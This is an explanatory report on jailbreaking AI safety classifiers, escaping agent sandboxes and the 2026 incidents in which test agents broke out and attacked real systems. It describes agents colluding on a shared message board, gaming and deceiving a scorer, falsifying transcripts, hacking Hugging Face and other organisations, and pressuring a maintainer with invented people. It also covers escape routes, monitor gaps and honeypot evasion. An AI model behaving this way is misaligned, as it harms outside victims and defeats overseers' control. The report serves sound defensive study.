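The low price alone is misleading, because the method took months to develop and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. The companies have since added specific countermeasures. AISI attacked the filter that was in use on 27 November 2025, apparently before the successor went into service.

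A more recent paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), suggests that the problem remained. It applied the same attack to three Claude models and checked the results with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, which may or may not have been the January design. The classifier failed to block between 92% and 100% of the attacks on 25 biology prompts, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Earlier attacks were less worrying because they often made the model much worse at its work. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two older attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

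Good filters can still make an attack take much more time and money. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI had broken every model it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against four models' safeguards in July. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. However, the toolkit recombines known methods, and FAR.AI says its figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

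Figures for a repaired filter can also look better than they are. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls in 2026, and that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is a fixed test on a single known attack, so it shows that the repair worked but gives little idea of how the classifier would do against the next attack.

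### Refusals and the release pause

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one blocked request in 2,000 across all traffic, but the wrongly blocked requests come disproportionately from people who work near a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced false alarms by having Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

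Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers it uses to filter out misuse. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as a general effort to improve security and alignment.

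Amodei's statement is a judgement rather than a measurement, but he had access to Anthropic's internal tests, and the company gave up revenue by acting on it. His statement also suggests that more capable models need more reliable filters. A leak rate that is tolerable when a model provides little more information than a textbook may be unacceptable when the model can guide a novice through a whole weapons project.

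### From chatbots to agents

Nearly all of these attackers were people or search programs working on a filter from outside, and most of the attacks were meant to get forbidden text from a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues say that their test, which used preset questions, leaves open how well the classifiers would work in other settings. Some of the tests by Nasr and colleagues involved agents with access to email and files, but those agents were the targets of the attacks. None of these tests directly shows what happens when an agent tries to get past a filter in pursuit of its own goals.

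One important difference between a novice building a weapon and an agent leaking a secret is how often each must succeed. Anthropic counts universal jailbreaks because the novice would need reliable answers at many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting all ten out of ten is only 0.6%. An agent trying to send a secret out of a sandbox may need to succeed just once, and with the same odds it has a 99.99% chance of doing so within ten attempts. By this measure, even the prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack did poorly. Each of the ten test questions yielded a half-detailed answer in at least four reports, although generous grading explains some of those.

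Weapons instructions are also easier to filter than an AI agent's actions. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but the same command to copy a folder to another machine may be a routine backup or a theft. The AI agent also writes the text or commands that the filter inspects, whereas an outside attacker has to get a guarded model to write them.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's human participants collectively succeeded every time. People evidently found openings that the search missed, which suggests that an agent with similar insight would be more dangerous than the search programs. The tests don't show how much the gap in ability between attacker and defender matters overall.

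On the other hand, an agent in a sandbox may get far fewer attempts. At one attempt per second, AISI's 660,000 queries would take more than a week and leave a long trail of blocked requests. This is why AISI advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since repeated attempts can defeat a filter that judges each one alone. A developer could also stop a contained agent after its third blocked action, which would have ended AISI's search almost at once. That only works if the agent's early attempts are bad enough for the filter to block.

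## What makes one sandbox harder to escape than another?

A sandbox is meant to keep most of the computer out of the agent's reach without having to judge what a command means, as a filter must. How well it works depends largely on how much it shares with its host, the computer it runs on.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disk and the network. A program makes a system call to request something from the kernel, such as opening a file. The kernel has complete control of the computer, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in how it handles a system call may gain that control too.

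A *container* is a group of ordinary programs that the host's kernel limits to a restricted view of the computer, with their own files and list of running programs. Containers start quickly and use few resources because they don't need a second operating system. But they share the host's kernel, so a flaw in any kernel function they can call could let a program escape. Linux has more than 400 of these functions, known as system calls, and Docker, a widely used container system, blocks only some of them by default.

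gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts an imitation kernel between the agent and the real one. This is a program that receives the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself. It can make only 84 different system calls to the real kernel, so an attacker has to take over the imitation and then find a flaw behind one of those 84. The drawback is that some software needs kernel functions that gVisor does not imitate.

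A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to get out it has to attack something on the host. One target is the hypervisor, which shares out the real processor and memory. On Linux this is usually KVM, part of the host's kernel. Another target is the monitor, a program on the host that imitates devices such as a disk, a network card and a screen. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, can imitate many devices, and the code that imitates each one runs on the host and processes data from the agent.

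A *minimal virtual machine*, or microVM, keeps the separate kernel but drops most of the devices. The monitor in Firecracker, which Amazon developed, can make only 55 different system calls. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in Firecracker, and companies selling sandboxes for AI agents, such as E2B and Vercel, also use microVMs. A microVM still shares KVM and the physical processor with its host. Programs that take turns on a processor leave traces in its caches, which hold recently used data, and one program can sometimes use those traces to infer another's secrets.

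*Physically separate hardware* removes these shared parts. An agent with its own computer can reach other computers only through a network cable, so it can attack only the software that handles network traffic and the services those computers offer over the network.

Each shared feature adds attack surface because the agent can send input of its choice to the feature's code. Suppose, for illustration, that each feature has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that allows an escape. With 10 shared features, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 10%, and with 50 it is about 39%. Removing an unused feature therefore reduces the risk even if nobody knows of a flaw in it.

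In tests, AI agents have escaped some sandboxes more easily than others. In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had escaped from a QEMU virtual machine three times, counting one attempt that crashed the host, but had failed to escape from Firecracker. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reported results on *SandboxEscapeBench*, a set of 18 containers with known weaknesses and five difficulty levels. The best models usually escaped at the two easiest levels, escaped 40% of the time at the third, and never escaped at the top two. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from every container at least once.

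Mythos Preview could process 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier models, so greater skill may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also planted the weaknesses, so the scores measure how well models exploit a badly kept container rather than how often they would escape from a well-kept one. Even so, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

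### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running code written by AI. They installed all five on the same kind of server with default settings, and assumed that the operator runs hostile code on their own computer. They looked at six properties:

- how many of 14 kernel functions and devices that past attacks have exploited a program in the sandbox can reach
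- how many of 28 checks reveal details of the host, such as its processor model
- whether the operator can add further protections
- which flaws in the engine (the software that does the isolating) became public in the two years to May 2026
- how quickly fixes reach the product
- whether the engine's developers publicly "fuzz" it, which means bombarding it with malformed input to expose faults

The table gives the results for five of these.

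| Product and engine | Risky functions reachable (of 14) | Host details revealed (of 28) | Escape flaws in two years | Engine version in the product | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor (imitation kernel) | 5 | 2 | 0 | Current | Continuous |
| e2b (Firecracker microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | None |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |
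| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days | Written but not run |
| daytona (runc container) | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current | Narrow |

Only gVisor clearly passed on resistance to escape. The three microVMs passed with reservations, and daytona failed. A clear pass required no escape flaws in the two years, plus either continuous fuzzing or a tight limit on system calls. Someone who gave more weight to a separate kernel could reasonably prefer Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the engines overall, and they note that no engine in the study combined a virtual machine with continuous public fuzzing.

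The counts of reachable functions are not directly comparable. In a microVM, most of these functions belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits one still has to get past the monitor. In daytona they belong to the host's kernel, so the same score of 11 is much worse for daytona than for microsandbox.

A small attack surface is also weak evidence that the remaining code is good. Firecracker had the tightest limit on system calls, yet both of its disclosed flaws were escape flaws. Libkrun had no disclosed flaws, but it also had no public fuzzing or published academic study, so perhaps nobody had looked hard. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written fuzzing code for 18 components, including one that contained an escape flaw. Their automatic checks compiled the fuzzing code without running it, and an outside auditor found the flaw by hand.

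The sandboxes differed most in how quickly they adopted fixes. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw. But arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona had the weakest isolation but received its fixes promptly. Some of its weakness comes from its own settings, which turn off several of Docker's usual protections, so a carefully configured container would probably do better.

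The study includes no live attacks and leaves out side channels and attacks by one customer on another. It also counts only flaws in the engines, of which there were 11 in two years, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. A container exposes its host to any of the 3,500 that an ordinary program can trigger, whereas gVisor and the microVMs prevent programs from reaching most of them.

### Guillotine

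These products isolate code that is probably not studying its own sandbox. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a new kind of computer for running a model that is assumed to be studying its sandbox.

The model and the hypervisor would run on separate processor cores, with separate memory and caches, and no wiring would connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. This removes the shared caches through which the model might learn how the hypervisor works. The hypervisor could pause the model's cores, read their memory or turn them off, but the model would have no instruction that could do the same to the hypervisor's cores.

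All the model's traffic would go through "ports" that the hypervisor controls. To send something over the network, the model writes a request into a small area of shared memory, then signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The same applies to disks and even to the graphics processors that do most of a model's calculations.

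If something looks wrong, the system can move through six levels of isolation. At the lowest level, the model works normally through its ports. The next three restrict the ports, close them, and cut the power and disconnect the cables. The last two damage the cables and destroy the hardware, for instance by flooding the building. Of the seven administrators who oversee these levels, five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. To get its isolation loosened, or to prevent it from being tightened, a model would have to persuade five people, which is much harder than persuading the lone gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games.

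The design requires trust in the hypervisor's software, the special chips, the physical switches and a detector for misbehavior by the model. Mickens and colleagues want a machine-checked proof that the software is correct. They suggest some existing methods for the detector but leave its design almost entirely unspecified. The detector is probably the weakest part, because it has the same problem as a filter.

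*Guillotine* presents a design without a prototype or measurements. It acknowledges that the design would make models more expensive to run, but nobody knows by how much. Checking every request to a graphics processor could add considerable expense.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype, built partly in response to that year's real breaches. It contains less than Guillotine would. It isolates the agent program that carries out the model's decisions, along with its tools, but the model can run elsewhere. In the paper's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol ran on OpenAI's servers.

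The agent program runs in one virtual machine, and a guard runs in another. Special processor features protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. When the agent opens a connection, the following happens:

1. The request goes to the guard through an area of memory that only the two machines share.
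2. The guard checks the destination against a list that the user has approved.
3. If the destination is on the list, the guard opens the connection itself and passes the data back and forth.

Requests to read or write files also go through the guard. The agent holds only fake passwords, which the guard replaces with real ones in requests to approved services. The guard also keeps a log on a separate service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the log has recorded it.

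An agent that took over its whole virtual machine, kernel included, would still have to send its files and network traffic through the guard. The user has to trust the processor, its built-in software and everything in the guard's machine, including a full Linux kernel, for this to be true. The user does not have to trust the host's operating system, which is unusual for a sandbox. But Airlock cannot prevent an agent from misusing an approved service. If the approved services include a site where anyone can post, the agent could publish a secret there. Some timing channels also remain.

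On 12 typical agent tasks, each run six times, Airlock raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Logging raised it to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the original. The work done on the computer itself took 33% longer, but the total rose less because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Data moved between the agent and the guard at 51–70% below the normal rate, so tasks that transfer large amounts of data would slow down more. Processors with the necessary features were not yet on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates them, and they expect the real hardware to be faster. They argue by analysis that Airlock is secure, and report no test in which an agent tried to break it.

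### Properties that recur in the stronger designs

gVisor, Firecracker, Guillotine and Airlock all have a small interface, in the sense that only a few kinds of request can cross the boundary. Permitted network traffic is part of that interface. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter could have let an agent send data to destinations that its operator had not approved. The flaw was in the filter, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

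Guillotine and Airlock also enforce their rules somewhere the agent cannot reach. Many agents lack this protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. Anyone who takes over such a program may also be able to bypass the check.

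Fast patching makes a big difference because a capable agent can find published flaws and write an attack for the system it is on. Trail of Bits now considers rapid updates a requirement and advises people to assume that older, slow-moving versions of Linux are vulnerable. gVisor's developers release fixes before they announce the flaws. For four recent flaws, the gap was 165 to 458 days, so anyone who updated regularly already had the fix when the announcement came. However, an agent can read the published source code and notice an unannounced fix, which leaves people who update slowly exposed for longer than they realise.

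Trail of Bits also recommends short sessions, each in a fresh environment. A fresh environment removes any tools or partial break-ins the agent has left in the sandbox, but it cannot undo an escape. The benefit of a time limit depends on how strict it is. In the container tests, Marchand and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process added roughly the same amount to its success rate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, halving a session makes it only slightly safer.

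A sandbox that survives one test may still fail a longer one. Trail of Bits thought its agent might have escaped from Firecracker with more time, and people soon found flaws the agent had missed. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM on 3 October. A researcher had found it through the company's reward programme and said it allowed a full escape. Vercel Sandbox runs on Firecracker, which relies on KVM. On 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration of an attack that gained full control of the host from inside Firecracker. Firecracker is probably still much harder to escape than QEMU, and the reported reward for the KVM flaw was $50,000. But both reports trace the problem to the Linux kernel, which even a minimal virtual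 machine needs on its host.

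## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In the escape tests, researchers told the agents to get out of their sandboxes. During 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies' systems without being asked. Most of the known cases began in cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Developers run these tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do.

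### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package library that it ran on its own network. The library was the only permitted path out of the sandboxes, and it could reach the internet to fetch packages.

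Some of the early trouble came in training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open without the internet. It tried and failed to get them through the library, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the library asking other agents for it. All the agents had the same library password, so they could leave and read notes without exploiting any flaw. Other agents soon added notes, and the library became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the library to reach the internet.

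Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet, but nobody stopped it. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the library, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to a hacking test called ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the library as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

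On 4 July, the agents sent the library so much traffic that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the shared password, blocked the known flaws and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the library again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

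On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. From 11 to 13 July, agents used the passwords and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 actions in total. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

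Meanwhile, agents were also attacking OpenAI's own network. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took full control of a group of research servers. On 20 July OpenAI connected the two break-ins, and on 21 July it made its part public.

OpenAI then removed the library from its research sandboxes, blocked their outgoing traffic, and required each to run in its own minimal virtual machine. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In Congress, two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill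 would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

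Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed and the attack could not have improved their scores.

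This is close to what Babcock and colleagues feared in 2016, when they described an agent that breaks into its host computer to raise its score in Super Mario. Their second requirement, that observations of the agent stay trustworthy, was also partly violated. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, apparently as small trials of a method for fooling the scorer.

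Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. The board let agents do things that a single agent probably could not have done. Some gave up their own chance of success to run an experiment for the others, and one sent out hundreds of assignments.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact the report. The investigation did not assess how well the safeguards worked. The investigators had six days on site and more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They found several errors in its analysis and expect that they missed others, so the counts are approximate. The story of the ignored warnings depends on OpenAI's own account,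 but much of it is embarrassing to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

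The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to TechSpot, a misunderstanding was to blame. The four incidents involved seven runs:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.
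- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it could not.

Seven runs is a tiny share of the total, but that share is a poor measure of how often Claude would attack a real system if it had the chance. Anthropic searched every run in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and in most of them the model may never have had a reason to try.

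Anthropic first described the incidents as something close to operational failures, because Claude had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. When the researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames the model's recklessness and its bias towards interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

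The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In 10 runs, about 8%, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of these runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, most of them part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that agents in other runs found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and 8% is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

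The agent's most serious attempt was to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It stresses that this was "not a case of a model escaping". The agents worked inside virtual machines and did not try to break out, so the incident provides no evidence about the sandbox's strength.

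Other companies had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Green (2026) mentions in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Google's Gemini also attacked some outside websites. In September, Moody (2026) described another OpenAI case in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, in which agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and edited it under a name that looked like an administrator's. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The word also suggests that the agents had abandoned their tasks, when most of them were trying much too hard to complete them.

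### Which failures a better narrow defence would have prevented

The agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox through flaws that nobody had known about, so faster updates could not have contained them at that point. A simpler design probably could have. If the library had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, an agent that took it over would still have been offline. If each agent had had its own copy, the agents could not have used the library as a message board. Both are narrow defences that work without anyone knowing what an agent is trying to do. They would have made the sandbox less convenient, since somebody would have had to choose the packages in advance.

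OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that the agents had used but kept a shared library with a connection to the internet. Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt library failed on 6 July, but less than two days later agents found a flaw that the repair did not cover. Similarly, on 9 July an agent that had broken out of the inner part of its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. The network controls stopped it, so it went through the library instead, a real-world example of what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

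Anthropic's test partner had left out the boundary, so the agents didn't have to break through one. Any working block on outgoing traffic would have prevented all four incidents. A simple check would probably have revealed the mistake. For example, a program could try to open an outside connection from within the sandbox before each run and cancel the run if it succeeded. But somebody has to doubt that the sandbox is set up correctly to add such a check. Anthropic and its partner apparently didn't, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

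AISI's case is harder because its agents needed the internet to download tools. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to its hacking exercises. A list of approved sites alone might not have been enough, because the agent did much of its damage on GitHub, a code-sharing site that is also an obvious place to download tools. The controls would have had to let agents download from GitHub but not post to it. That rule is harder to enforce than a ban on the whole site, but it still concerns the agent's actions rather than its intentions.

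OpenAI also had alarms that worked. Its staff saw the disallowed internet access in late May and had an alert about the same test in June, so a more sensitive detector would have added little. But no rule required anyone to stop the test. OpenAI has since written a rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI did better with a general security alert that wasn't designed for the purpose. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, although by then the agents had been active on the internet for about three days.

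Some of OpenAI's other defences were switched off for these tests. Its automated monitors, which check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident and with it in mind, so the claim rests on a test against a known attack. Anthropic ran a similar check of its own monitors and found that one new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the four.

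OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its commercial products can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. But the agents are still able to carry out such attacks. With tens of thousands of agents sharing a message board, a few that still try may be enough, because the others can copy what they find.

### Neglected basics or a new kind of problem?

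Many security practitioners saw little that was new. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Plenty in the record supports him. OpenAI gave many agents the same password, let an untrusted program talk to a service with internet access, and restarted its tests before it understood the break-in. Green adds that it rebuilt the library without repairing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a published Linux flaw to take over one of OpenAI's servers.

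However, the basics have become harder to get right. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses Trail of Bits' warning about off-the-shelf virtual machines. A company could once assume that nobody would spend days looking for unknown flaws in an internal package library, but OpenAI had hundreds of agents doing this at once and sharing what they found. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of its open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

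In September, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took a position between these two, saying that known methods would have prevented the main incident but that containing future agents will require new ones. The first claim is well supported, since nearly everything OpenAI changed afterwards, from blocked traffic to stronger virtual machines, was standard practice somewhere. The second is a forecast that the incidents can't confirm or refute, because the known methods were not fully in place. The one later piece of evidence is from late September, when, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had found a way to contact an outside chatbot. By then OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation. The agent may have exploited another gap in OpenAI's use of the known methods, rather than a limit of the methods themselves.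 If so, even a company with every reason to be careful had trouble applying them completely.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether sandboxing is sufficient when agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another through shared services. If two flawless sandboxes each let an agent read from and write to the same library, one agent can leave a message for the other without either breaking out. An engineer who inspected either sandbox alone would find nothing wrong. But a language model may treat the text it reads as an instruction, so the first agent can affect what the second does, including with permissions that only the second has. In the OpenAI case, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

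Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs covers part of this. OpenAI treated its library as trusted, although the library had not been designed to keep its users apart. Giving every agent its own copy of each service would close the obvious channel, but not the covert channels between programs that share hardware. It also would not stop agents with internet access from communicating, since they can leave messages on any public page that accepts text, as AISI's agents did on GitHub and OpenAI's did on the German wiki. Separating agents would have prevented none of Anthropic's incidents, because each involved a single agent working alone.

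Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien read the events as early signs of worse to come. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that might also be the last. Several facts fit this view. Nobody had trained the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it for a test score they could have got without the attack. A repair set them back for less than two days. One of the early attempts to get around the restrictions came during a spreadsheet task, so the behaviour is not limited to models told to hack.

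The incidents of 2026 are evidence about reckless agents more than about hostile ones. The agents were pursuing test scores, and the investigators found that they tried to deceive the scorer rather than the people at OpenAI. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond their assigned task. Some agents also stopped when they understood what they were doing. These facts don't show that a more capable agent would behave the same way.

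The agents' recklessness also made them easier to catch. OpenAI's agents crashed the service they depended on, and AISI's agents argued in public with the person they were trying to fool. Even so, OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sighting to respond fully. An agent with a reason to avoid notice would presumably have given defenders fewer chances to catch it.

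## Do traps work on an agent that may suspect them?

An agent trying to avoid notice can make most of its actions look like ordinary work. Defenders set traps in the hope that it will still touch something no honest agent would.

### Why traps give few false alarms

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no real purpose. A honeytoken, or canary, is decoy data, such as a fake password, file or web link. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes it as data "whose sole purpose is to alert you when it is accessed".

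Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches all ten but flags 0.1% of the legitimate actions raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. If the agent touches a decoy once in every ten million legitimate actions, the decoy raises one false alarm every ten days. Somebody still has to act on the real alarms, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in 2026.

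The assumption that honest users won't touch a trap is less safe with AI agents. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an honest agent had the correct key for its task in its instructions. It looked around anyway, found a planted key, chose it over the correct one and lost its access. This is a false alarm if the defender is looking for thieves, but arguably a true one if the defender wants agents to stay within their limits.

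### The attacker's arithmetic

Suppose a share *q* of the possible targets are decoys and the attacker cannot tell which. A hit on a real target gains the attacker *G*, and a hit on a decoy costs *L*, perhaps because the defender shuts the attacker out. Attacking a random target pays, on average, only when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 300, the threshold is 25%. With 10% decoys, the attacker gains 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60 per attack, but with 40% it loses 60. Fake passwords take almost no effort to make, so a defender can often go well past the threshold.

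The defender needs more decoys if the attacker can partly distinguish them from real targets. Suppose 80% of decoys and 10% of real targets look suspicious to the attacker, and it avoids anything suspicious. If half of all targets are decoys, decoys make up only 18% of the targets it still considers, so attacking is worthwhile again. To deter it, the defender now needs 60% of all targets to be decoys, rather than 25%.

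Suspicion also helps the defender somewhat, because the attacker now leaves a tenth of the real targets alone. *Deception by Design* (2015), a game-theory paper, shows that an attacker's ability to detect deception can leave the defender better off. Defenders can also encourage mistaken suspicion. In one model surveyed in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick et al., 2017), the defender can spend resources to make a normal system look like a honeypot.

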